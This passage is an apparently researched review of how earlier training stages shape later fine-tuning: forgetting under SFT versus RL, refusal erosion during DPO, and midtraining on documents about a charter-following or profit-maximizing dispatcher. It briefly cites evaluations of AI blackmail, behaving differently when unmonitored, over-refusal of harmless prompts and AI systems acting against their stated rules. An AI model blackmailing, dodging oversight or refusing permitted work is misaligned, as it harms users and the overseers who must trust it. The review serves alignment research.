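How much a model forgets also depends on the training method used in the later stage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning (GRPO). Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their performance on unrelated tests.

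Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task's prompts have shifted. They measure the shift with the KL divergence

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log[ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

averaged over prompts x. Here π₀ is the model before the stage, π is the model after it, and the sum runs over the possible answers y.

Reinforcement learning tends to produce a small shift because it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just generated. Suppose a model gives two correct answers to a prompt probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer 0.2. Rewarding correct answers removes the wrong one and can leave the other two in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. An SFT dataset that always uses the second correct answer would push its probability to 1. Both models would then always be right, but the SFT model would have changed much more. Shenfeld and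 colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, policy-gradient training (the family that includes GRPO) ends at the perfectly accurate model closest to the starting one. The proof uses the divergence with π and π₀ swapped, so it doesn't exactly match the quantity they use to predict forgetting.

They tested the idea most thoroughly on a small network trained to label images of handwritten digits and clothing. They retrained it to say whether digits were odd or even, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of how far the weights had moved, including one that weighted each parameter by its Fisher information, accounted for only 34% to 58%. The network forgot even less after SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence than after reinforcement learning,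 so the choice of answers mattered more than the training method. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

In a concurrent study, *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results for the largest Llama model, in percentage points. The drop is the average fall in accuracy on the tasks the model did not train on, which include two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

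| New task | Gain from SFT | Drop elsewhere | Gain from GRPO | Drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Many reinforcement learning setups penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, but removing this penalty made little difference in most cases, so it does not explain the result. SFT on correct answers written by the original model still caused severe forgetting. When the team generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. To avoid forgetting, the answers apparently have to come from a model close to the current version.

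Rofin and colleagues found that SFT at lower learning rates forgets less, even when the model reaches the same training loss, so a low learning rate might be a simpler explanation. Chen and colleagues also found that lower rates reduced forgetting, but their SFT models then fell short of the target performance, even with more passes over the data.

The advantage of on-policy training is thus better supported than the law proposed to explain it. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not always hold in their experiments. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law and derives a limit on a related method, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. If the teacher favors different correct answers than the original model does, the student moves farther from the original model than the task requires and should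 forget more.

### Distance moved and damage done

How far the weights moved predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiment, and *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports the same problem in larger models. When two models are fine-tuned on a narrow task, their weights can move about equally far while the models lose very different amounts of broad ability.

The paper also describes a pattern it calls trajectory lock-in. Under fixed training conditions, a plot of broad ability against loss on the narrow task follows one curve, and many methods meant to preserve broad ability only change how quickly the model moves along it. Moving the model to a better curve requires turning the updates toward flatter directions, as in the example with two weights. Because a model that seems to forget less may only have learned less of the new task, a fair comparison of forgetting must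 match models on how much they have learned, as Watts and colleagues did. In that comparison, their sharpness-aware midtraining put the model on a better curve before fine-tuning began.

The features that an early stage produces can also affect how much a network forgets later. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies small networks that each generate one picture. People evolved some of these networks by selecting pictures they liked, and these forgot much less during fine-tuning than networks trained by gradient descent. The evolved networks were also smaller and had unusual architectures, but a large standard network built to mimic their features resisted forgetting too, so the features are the more likely cause.

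A model can resist forgetting without losing its ability to learn. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze one group of a language model's parameters at a time during fine-tuning. Much of the forgetting came from changes to the output weights for tokens absent from the new data. Freezing those weights reduced forgetting without slowing learning, but it didn't work when an extreme learning rate had badly damaged the model.

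### Putting specialized data into pretraining

Companies often save their specialized data for fine-tuning, when a model has to change most to learn it. They could also mix some of that data into pretraining. Researchers have tested this on one-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on 200 billion tokens, using collections of about 300 million tokens on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs. For some models, one of these collections made up to 5% of the pretraining text, repeated as often as necessary to reach that share. They then fine-tuned all the models on the specialized text until loss on held-out examples stopped improving.

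Early exposure lowered the final loss on held-out specialized text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry, and the models also forgot less of their general knowledge. The gain was largest where the specialized text least resembled ordinary web pages. On proofs, a one-billion-parameter model with early exposure outperformed a three-billion-parameter model without it. Replaying general text during fine-tuning did not remove the advantage.

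Generalization also improved. At a 5% share, the model had gone through the music collection more than 33 times before fine-tuning. Yet at the same training loss during fine-tuning, it did better on held-out music than a model seeing the collection for the first time. The general text around each repeated passage seems to have kept the model from memorizing as much.

These models began fine-tuning with a lower loss on the specialized text, so they needed smaller changes to their weights. The smaller changes could explain much of the reduced forgetting, even if a given change would have done the same damage to either model.

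## Models that test alike and respond differently to the same training

When Watts and colleagues varied only the optimizer in midtraining, benchmark scores barely changed, but the models later forgot different amounts. Changing the data in an early stage can also have an effect that ordinary tests don't detect. The most direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, whose six OLMo 2 branches differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining.

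### Refusal lost during the same preference training

The shared SFT used 100,000 examples, and the shared DPO used 60,000 pairs of responses. The DPO pairs rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety, so any drop in refusals was a side effect. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters.

Besides refusal erosion, the fall in the refusal rate during DPO, they report each branch's protection:

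protection = erosion of the web-text branch − erosion of the branch in question

Positive protection means a branch lost less refusal than the web-text branch did. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for the branch whose last window was safety text. It leaves out test prompts that also appeared in the safety text.

| Harmful prompts | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
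|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

Before DPO, the web-text branch refused slightly more of the prompts than the safety-text branch (89.5% against 88.2%). After DPO, it refused fewer, about 57% against 64%. About two thirds of the safety text's protective effect comes from results on XSTest, which has only 200 harmful prompts.

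The branches may have been less alike before DPO than their scores suggest. The safety-text branch scored 24.8% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing on a test with four options per question. When a test is this hard for the models, their scores cannot show whether one branch knows more than another.

In the one pair of runs that the researchers checked, DPO changed both branches' weights equally, by about 0.17% of their size in each layer, so the gap is not explained by DPO barely changing the safety-text branch. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize refusals by their meaning, agreed with the phrase matching on 97% to 99% of responses and showed a similar gap, so the phrase matching misjudging one branch's style does not explain it either.

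### Which text protects refusal and when it has to come

Most of the other windows gave little or no protection. Mathematical text and a differently filtered collection of web text did not help. Writing about how AI systems should behave had almost no overall effect, even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, so copying such phrases from the window is unlikely to explain the result.

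The effect of synthetic educational text is harder to explain by safety content. This text protected refusal strongly on XSTest but only weakly on AdvBench. After DPO, this branch's average refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety-text branch's. Lu and colleagues do not establish what the two kinds of text have in common. A branch with no extra window lost 37.8 points, so even ordinary web text helped a little.

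Two more branches trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, refusal fell by 20.9 points in the branch that trained on the safety text last and by 35.9 points in the branch that trained on it first. The larger drop was about what it would have been without any safety text, so the 500 million tokens of web text that followed were enough to remove the protection.

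The protection also depends on how large the window is compared with all the training before it. The main experiment forked the model after 49 billion tokens, so the window was about 1% of prior training. Protection at that fork was 9.1 points on a slightly different set of prompts. It fell to 3.0 points with a fork after 504 billion tokens and to about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure varied so much between seeds that it could also be zero. At the original fork, a window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none.

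This seriously limits the method's use on a released model. One percent of 4 trillion tokens is 40 billion, and Lu and colleagues had only 219 million distinct tokens of safety text. Some midtraining stages are long enough, but developers mostly fill them with other material.

### Reinforcement learning and a second model family

The gap also appeared when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, training the web-text and safety-text branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned to answer about 59% of new problems correctly, but the web-text branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text branch's by 6.1. After training on a second arithmetic task, which the branches again learned equally well, the refusal rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. Equal learning matters because a branch that learned less might also have lost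 less refusal.

The researchers then repeated the DPO experiment on Pythia, another one-billion-parameter model, and found an even larger gap. The web-text branch's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell 25.3 points, from 84.3% to 59.0%, while the safety-text branch's fell 10.5 points, from 79.6% to 69.1%. The two branches did not match before DPO, but the safety-text branch refused less often then, so a higher starting rate cannot explain its advantage.

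### Refusing more without being safer

The safety-text branch kept its refusals indiscriminately. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless or borderline prompts that resemble harmful ones, it lost 13.5 points less refusal than the web-text branch. This is about the same protection as on the harmful XSTest prompts in the same run. The late safety text therefore seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, not an ability to tell which requests are harmful. (The two Pythia branches did refuse harmless prompts equally often after DPO.)

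The branch also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability tests, a gap that was already present before DPO. The branches differed at most weakly when WildGuard scored responses for harmfulness rather than refusal. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining history can change how a model responds to DPO, but it does little to show that late safety text makes the final model safer.

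### Skills that survive because the model met them earlier

The music models from *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, used earlier as an example of retention, show a similar hidden effect on skills. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million and one billion parameters on about 10 and 20 billion tokens, mostly web text. They then trained the models on a specialty, either music or general instruction tasks, until the loss on held-out examples stopped improving. Some models had already seen specialty data during pretraining. Finally, the researchers trained the models on 200 million tokens from a different field, such as chemistry.

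In one set of runs, the researchers varied how much of the music data also appeared in pretraining, from none to all of it. This made almost no difference to the loss on music after the second stage. But after the chemistry stage, models that had seen more of the music data in pretraining had a lower loss on music.

Early exposure also meant more music training in total, which might explain the benefit. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which every model saw each piece of music text once, either in pretraining or in the music stage. Saving all of it for the music stage gave the lowest loss on music immediately after that stage. Moving some of it into pretraining raised that loss but lowered the loss on music after chemistry training. They conclude that the best division puts some of the music text in each stage.

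The experiments also used many learning rates for the last two stages. Among models that had learned the newest subject equally well, those with early exposure generally remembered the specialty better, so slower learning in the third stage does not explain their advantage. The one exception was one-billion-parameter models that learned instruction tasks and then music. Early exposure gave them no clear benefit with the original collection of instructions, but it did help with a more modern collection.

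The benefit could grow if the second stage included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, or replay of a little web text. Both helped the smaller models keep their specialty. In the larger models, dropout still helped, but replay mainly preserved performance on web text.

### The theory of specialized features

The proposed explanation is that early exposure lets a model store a specialty in features that other data do not use. A model without that exposure has to learn the specialty by changing features it also needs for other text, and later training can easily reverse those changes.

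A small model shows how this could work. It predicts s + a·b for music text and s for all other text. The correct output is 2 for music and 1 for everything else. The weights a and b start very close to zero, where training changes them slowly because the gradient for each is proportional to the other.

| Pretraining data | After pretraining | After music training | After chemistry training | Final prediction for music |
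|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | s = 1, a·b ≈ 0 | s ≈ 2, a·b ≈ 0 | s = 1, a·b ≈ 0 | about 1 |
| Web text and music | s = 1, a·b = 1 | s = 1, a·b = 1 | s = 1, a·b = 1 | 2 |

In the first row, music training raises s to nearly 2 before a·b grows noticeably, and chemistry training then undoes the change. In the second row, the web text keeps pulling s toward 1 during pretraining, so the model can fit the music only by increasing a·b. Chemistry text gives a and b no gradient, so the music skill survives. Both models predict music correctly after the second stage, so a test at that point could not distinguish them.

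The paper also gives a proof for a linear network with two layers of weights, but its assumptions contradict each other. Let β be the strength of a specialized feature in the specialty data and σ the strength of a shared feature that the specialty changes. The proof requires β to be greater than σ, so that the network learns the specialized feature first when pretrained on mixed data. Its other assumptions imply that β is less than half of σ. The mechanism may still be right, as it is in the small model, but the theorem does not establish it. The researchers did not look for such features inside their language models.

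They did find a related pattern in a public seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They fine-tuned its SFT version on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 SFT examples. It forgot less of the familiar examples, meaning those the base model already predicted well. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, forgetting was about four times lower for the familiar ones. This comparison is only correlational. The familiar examples may use more ordinary language, which chemistry training disturbs less.

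### Whether early or late exposure is better

Lu and colleagues found that safety text had to come last, whereas the music experiments showed a benefit from earlier exposure. These findings are compatible because "earlier" in the music experiments means before the music stage. Nearly all the models trained on music again just before chemistry, so they also saw music late.

Lu and colleagues compared two positions for safety text within the last billion tokens of pretraining. When the safety text came first, the model then trained on 500 million tokens of unrelated text and never saw the safety text again. SFT included examples of refusals, but not the critiques of unsafe drafts that made up much of the safety text. The music studies tested whether a model kept what the early data taught, while Lu and colleagues tested whether it kept refusals that SFT taught later.

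A direct comparison would put the same safety text at the beginning of pretraining, at the end, or evenly throughout, and then give every model the same later stages. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and added safety material, including rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals, starting at the beginning, after 20% of training, or after 60%, and continuing to the end.

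With ordinary sampling, the models that started seeing safety material at 20% or 60% were the safest after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the safest were those that had started at 0% or 20%, so a ranking made before this last stage would again have been misleading. Every model saw safety material until the end, so the models that started earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues therefore did not separate the effect of starting early from the effect of seeing more.

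### Repeated solutions in an earlier fine-tuning stage

All of these experiments varied pretraining. The closest match that varied a fine-tuning stage is *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026). Some methods teach a model to reason by training it many times on the same small set of worked solutions. Sheikh tested whether this repetition makes the skill easier to damage later.

The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, already solved about 95% of the competition mathematics test problems. Sheikh fine-tuned copies of the model on its own correct solutions to other problems, giving each copy the same number of updates. One copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another trained on 4,480 solutions once each. A third trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a newly sampled solution each time. Comparing it with the other two separates the effect of repeating the text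 from the effect of having few problems.

Each copy was then trained on something other than mathematics. The table shows the share of test problems solved. For the last two columns, the learning rate was three times that of the reasoning stage, and for the final column, the training data was puzzles with only their answers.

| First fine-tuning stage | Before the next stage | One pass of instruction tuning | Harsh instruction tuning | Harsh answer-only training |
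|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Solutions seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Few problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The third copy stayed as accurate as the second, so the damage comes from seeing the same text repeatedly. Two new sets of training runs gave the same result, as did experiments on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and a model from another family. But the size of the effect varied widely, with repetition adding between 12.6 and 61.1 points of accuracy loss under harsh instruction tuning.

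The later training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. After harsh instruction tuning, five updates on a total of 160 new worked solutions restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Replaying the original solutions could also prevent most of the damage. In a gentler later stage, repetition lowered accuracy by 13.1 points, but by only 1.1 points when the original solutions made up 6.25% of each batch.

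Sheikh's experiment is stronger evidence about fine-tuning stages than the comparison by Acikgoz and colleagues, because Sheikh changed only how the solutions were presented and used a next stage that did not train the tested skill. It has two main limits. All the training used LoRA, so the result might differ when fine-tuning changes every weight, and the base model already had the skill. When Sheikh taught a method the base model lacked, for multiplying in base 7, repetition mostly made the model learn less in the first place.

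Evidence that the choice of safety examples has a similar effect is much weaker. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Llama 2 7B trained on the same chats and 5,000 safety examples. The safety examples resembled the next stage's data for one version but not for the other. The versions had harmfulness scores of 7.0% and 6.7%, respectively, which rose to 44.7% and 39.7% after the same fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. This gap is small, and the pattern was not consistent. With only 1,000 safety examples, a random selection gave a worse result than either deliberate one.

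### Path dependence without a measured basin

Neither Lu and colleagues nor the early-exposure team measured the loss between their branches. Their experiments show path dependence but give no evidence that different histories put models in different basins. Lu and colleagues' branches shared their first 49 billion tokens and all their SFT data, so they could well be linearly connected.

Other explanations fit the results at least as well. DPO moved the safety-text and web-text branches equally far but removed different amounts of refusal. That could happen inside a single basin if one branch's refusals were more fragile in the direction DPO moved its weights. Sheikh similarly suggests that repeated solutions may leave the weights more sensitive to any later change, but did not test this.

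*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes neural networks with different training histories that reached similar accuracy after training under the same conditions, but whose internal representations remained distinguishable. The practical consequences in that study seem to have been modest, so a lasting internal difference does not by itself imply a large difference in later learning.

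### Tests that predict the next stage better

The usual score after SFT also poorly predicts which model will be best after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT and then reinforcement learning on mathematics. In one group of 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, the score after SFT accounted for only 43% of the variation in the final score. Repeating the SFT data up to eight times gave better scores after SFT than repeating it twice, but visibly worse scores after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly but led to lower final scores.

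Unlike Lu and colleagues' branches, these models started the last stage with unequal scores. Some had less room to improve, so we would expect the gap to shrink somewhat. A complete reversal in the ranking is harder to explain that way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, which compared SFT losses on logic puzzles. For a small Qwen3 model, the loss that trained only on tokens the model already considered likely gave the best score before reinforcement learning and the worst score after it.

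Kang and colleagues found two other measurements that predicted the final score more accurately, in some cases accounting for an additional 50 percentage points of the variation. One is the loss on worked solutions the model has not seen, which rises when SFT has gone on too long. The other is the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts. However, Zhang and colleagues found that success over many attempts did not always preserve the ranking either.

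Sheikh found a possible warning sign for repeated solutions. Before any later training, the copy trained on them gave the base model's own solutions about 10% less probability per token, while the copies trained on each solution once showed almost no change. But this measure can give false alarms. Another copy, trained without repetition on the base model's most typical solutions, moved three quarters as far from the base model as the repeated-solution copy did, yet neither harsh stage harmed it.

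Sheikh recommends testing a model again after the next stage of training. For reinforcement learning, a short trial on a copy of the model may not be enough. Kang and colleagues point out that the model that improves fastest at first may not have the highest final score.

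## How earlier training decides what ambiguous later data teaches

Training data is underspecified when two rules or motives predict every example equally well and differ only on new cases. If two models with different histories train on the same underspecified data and then act differently on the new cases, the difference must come from their earlier training. Such data is therefore the most direct way to test whether one stage shapes how a model generalizes from a later one.

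In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded small agents for reaching an object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent that seeks red things earns the same reward as one that seeks crosses. The two behave differently only in a new maze with a red ring in one corner and a blue cross in another.

### Choosing a crew by charter or by price

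Baines and colleagues apply the same idea to language models with a trading-run task, in which the model acts as a dispatcher who assigns each run to one of several crews. Under the charter, a crew qualifies only if its skill is at least the run's difficulty, it has made fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and three more rules break ties. Price is not a factor in the charter. The rival motive, called Coin, is to maximize profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew because the payment for a run is fixed.

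In one training example, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Only the crew called Kest qualifies, because it has skill 5 and the other four crews have 2 or 3. Kest is also the cheapest at 405 coins in total, and the next cheapest, Uvara, costs 510. A dispatcher following the charter and one maximizing profit would therefore both choose Kest. If Kest charged 200 coins more, the dispatcher following the charter would still choose it, but the one maximizing profit would choose Uvara. Because price and the charter are independent, the researchers could generate cases where the two motives agree or conflict.

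Each model went through three stages. Midtraining updated all the weights on an equal mix of ordinary text and synthetic documents, such as memos, audit reports and newspaper articles, about dispatchers with one of the two motives. The control model's midtraining used only ordinary text. Each model then went through SFT on 100 million tokens of general instruction data, and finally was trained on the task with a LoRA update on 8,192 assignments. The main model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters and was midtrained on 190 million tokens of synthetic documents (47.5 million distinct tokens, each used four times). The team also tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and document budgets from 1 million to 1 billion tokens.

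The two midtrained GLM models were trained on assignments where the two motives agreed. In conflict cases, they then acted on the motive from their own midtraining documents 90% and 92% of the time, as reported earlier. The control followed the charter in 37% of these cases and chose the cheapest crew in 55%. So the documents moved the model far from the control's mild tendency to choose profit, in both directions.

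The effect depended on model size. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time, whatever its midtraining. For the 12-billion-parameter version, 1 million tokens of charter documents had no visible effect, but it followed the charter 39% of the time after 5 million tokens and 65% after 50 million. GLM followed the charter 84% of the time after 20 million tokens, which was close to its limit, and a billion tokens did no better than 190 million.

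### Adding a behavior or changing the lesson

A midtrained model might follow the charter simply because it already did so before the last stage. That would be retention. To separate this from an effect on later learning, Baines and colleagues propose a measure that compares four models:

interaction = (both − fine-tuning only) − (midtraining only − neither)

Each term is the rate of the behavior in a model that had both stages, one of them, or neither. The result is zero if midtraining raises the rate by the same amount with and without fine-tuning.

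They did not report this figure for the dispatcher task, but it can be calculated from their results. Before training on the assignment examples, the charter-midtrained GLM model followed the charter in 33% of conflict cases and the control did in 16%. Afterward the rates were 90% and 37%. The interaction is therefore (90 − 37) − (33 − 16), or 36 percentage points. Many of the early answers were malformed, which lowers both early rates. But the ratio of answers that followed the charter to answers that chose the cheapest crew was almost the same in both models, at 33% to 14% for the midtrained model and 16% to 7% for the control. The charter documents had barely changed the model's relative preference for the charter over the lowest cost until it trained on examples that fit both.

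Baines and colleagues found less of an effect in other tests, including an attempt to reproduce model spec midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026. In one version, the model first trains on documents that connect a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America. Fine-tuning then teaches it to favor cream cheese, and the researchers test whether it comes to value affordability or America more widely. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The strongest result for affordability came from a model that showed no effect for America.

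Researchers have also midtrained a model on a developer's actual principles. They took 40 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, generated 394 million tokens of documents about them, and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model on these documents and ordinary text. They midtrained a control model on ordinary text only. They tested both models after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

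At all three points, the constitutional models gave more aligned answers to safety questions, including questions unlike the documents. Their blackmail rate in a test scenario was also lower, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. After SFT, they lost their advantage in tests where a user applied pressure over two turns, values conflicted, or the model might behave differently when unmonitored. Presenting the most central values first, or adding written reasoning to the documents, made little lasting difference.

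This is good evidence that the effect of midtraining lasted through SFT, but weak evidence that midtraining changed what SFT taught. SFT made every model more likely to blackmail, but the gap between the midtrained models and the control changed by only about 0.2 points. Midtraining therefore lowered the blackmail rate without making the models respond less to SFT. The study also didn't test the same material during SFT, so it cannot show that midtraining was the better stage for it.

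### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

Fine-tuning data can also be underspecified because it covers only part of what a developer wants. Baines and colleagues tested this with assignments that always favored the charter but never depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew: the weekly limit and a tie-break based on how often a crew had been passed over. A model could answer every training example correctly without learning either rule.

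The control learned the five demonstrated rules about as well as the midtrained model did, so the documents were unnecessary for those. On cases that depended on the two undemonstrated rules, charter midtraining raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The documents helped much less than demonstrations, which led both models to follow the rules in nearly every case.

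About half of the charter documents included a worked example of a specific assignment, so midtraining had already provided something close to demonstrations. When the team replaced the worked examples for the two missing rules with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In a separate test on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, they removed the worked examples for every rule before ambiguous fine-tuning. The model then followed the charter in 37% of conflict cases, compared with 65% when the documents included worked examples and 22% for the control. The weaker effect without worked examples is a problem for the most ambitious use of midtraining, teaching behavior that developers cannot demonstrate at all.

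A second invented setting gave a worse result. The team midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the language with rules such as ending every line in two semicolons. Fine-tuning then demonstrated four of the rules and left out four others. On problems designed to call for the missing rules, GLM used them 75% of the time before fine-tuning and 50% after the larger amount of fine-tuning. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model fell from 48% to 9%. The fine-tuning solutions didn't use these rules, and the models may have learned not to use them either.

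### Weaker effects under reinforcement learning

All of these results come from supervised training. To test reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason, so they midtrained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and added the resulting change in weights to the public instruction-tuned version. This is the task-vector arithmetic described earlier, and it worked, though the effect was smaller than in GLM. After supervised training on ambiguous assignments, the model with the charter vector followed the charter in 40% of conflict cases and the control in 20%. (The paper's text puts the gain at 34 points, which does not match its own full results.)

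After reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments without written reasoning, the gap was only about 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the models could reason first, charter midtraining gave a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after it. In their reasoning, the models often used phrases from the charter documents, sometimes word for word, to narrow the options, but still chose the cheapest crew.

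One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only choices the model already makes. Before any training on the task, the model with the charter vector chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice, 32% against 26%. On ambiguous assignments, acting on either motive earns the reward, so training could have reinforced whichever motive was already more common, though the researchers did not test this.

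OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar loss in a model about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AI systems behave well, and another on a matching set in which they behave badly. Both then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and related questions, without safety training. The copies still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but scored about the same on most of the chat tests. On tests where the model acted as an agent, neither copy's average score differed from that of a copy without such midtraining. The experiment is more a test of how long the effects of midtraining last than of how midtraining settles ambiguity, because the later data was not designed to fit two motives.

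Some of the evidence is positive. Baines and colleagues write that the effects of Anthropic's training on constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found that midtraining could influence which properties a 120-billion-parameter model generalized from data that mixed good and bad properties. The result did not carry over reliably to the 30- and 550-billion-parameter versions.

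### How an earlier stage can break a tie

In the two-weight example near the start, the copies generalized differently because they began the last stage with different weights, which already gave different outputs on the new input. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case where an earlier stage affects generalization even though the models start the later stage with identical outputs.

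One study uses diagonal linear networks, which predict β1·x1 + β2·x2 + ... and build each coefficient β from products of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. After pretraining, the researchers reset the network so that it outputs zero for every input, but the first layer keeps larger weights for the features that pretraining used. Fine-tuning can change those features' coefficients more easily, because the first-layer weight multiplies the effect of any change to the second-layer weight.

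In one of the regimes they derive, fine-tuning ends at the coefficients that fit the new data with the smallest value of

Σ β(fine-tuned)² / |β(pretrained)|

This reduces the penalty for using a feature if pretraining relied on it. Suppose pretraining gave copy A the coefficients 3 and 1, and copy B the coefficients 1 and 3. After the reset, both train on one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2, which requires only that the two coefficients add up to 2. Copy A ends at (1.5, 0.5), which has the smallest penalty, 2.25/3 + 0.25/1 = 1, compared with 1.33 for an even split. Copy B ends at (0.5, 1.5). On the new input (1, −1), copy A predicts 1 and copy B predicts −1. No behavioral test before fine-tuning could have distinguished them, since both gave zero for every input.

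Earlier training does not always have this influence. If the initial weights are very large, or the reset leaves the second layer with very large weights, the penalty becomes the same for every feature, and both copies end at (1, 1). Anguita and colleagues also trained image classifiers on 98 categories of photographs and fine-tuned them on two others. The scale of the initial weights affected how well the fine-tuned classifiers generalized, broadly in line with the theory. These experiments support the theory's claims about initial weights more than its claims about the content of pretraining.

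Brown and Young's experiments show how the choice of an earlier goal affects what agents learn later. They trained some agents on two goals in succession, then offered them pairs of objects, including combinations the agents had never seen. They explain the choices by assuming that each agent gives a value to every color and shape, and that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their sum reaches a target. The table shows a simplified version in which the target is 2 and every feature is equally easy to learn.

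| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

An agent that has learned to seek red crosses already gives a black cross a value of 1. Further training needs to add only 1 more, which it divides between "black" and "cross". The agent therefore ends up valuing black half as much as it would have without the first stage. It would still choose a red ring over a black one, even though its latest training rewarded only black objects.

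The real agents followed the same pattern. Old values persisted, and a feature shared by both goals grew stronger, which limited the value the new feature gained. When Brown and Young fitted their model to 298 agents, a version that ignored the first stage predicted the agents' choices less well than the full model, while a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model. Order had a real but small effect in these mazes, and most of the influence came from what the agents had trained on, regardless of when. Each agent was a small network trained once, so the finding may not extend to language models.

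### A prior that settles ties, or a basin that resists evidence

One well-chosen extra example would remove the earlier stage's effect in the diagonal network, as in the two-weight example. In the ship experiment, 164 contrary examples, or 2% of the training data, removed much of the effect of midtraining. The table compares the midtrained GLM models with the control, all with 190 million tokens of midtraining.

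| Choice measured in conflict cases | Contrary examples in fine-tuning | Midtrained toward this choice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | None | 90% | 37% |
| Charter | 2% | 13% | 5% |
| Cheapest crew | None | 92% | 55% |
| Cheapest crew | 2% | 46% | 9% |

Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal in both directions, but the profit-midtrained model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's choice (46% vs. 38%).

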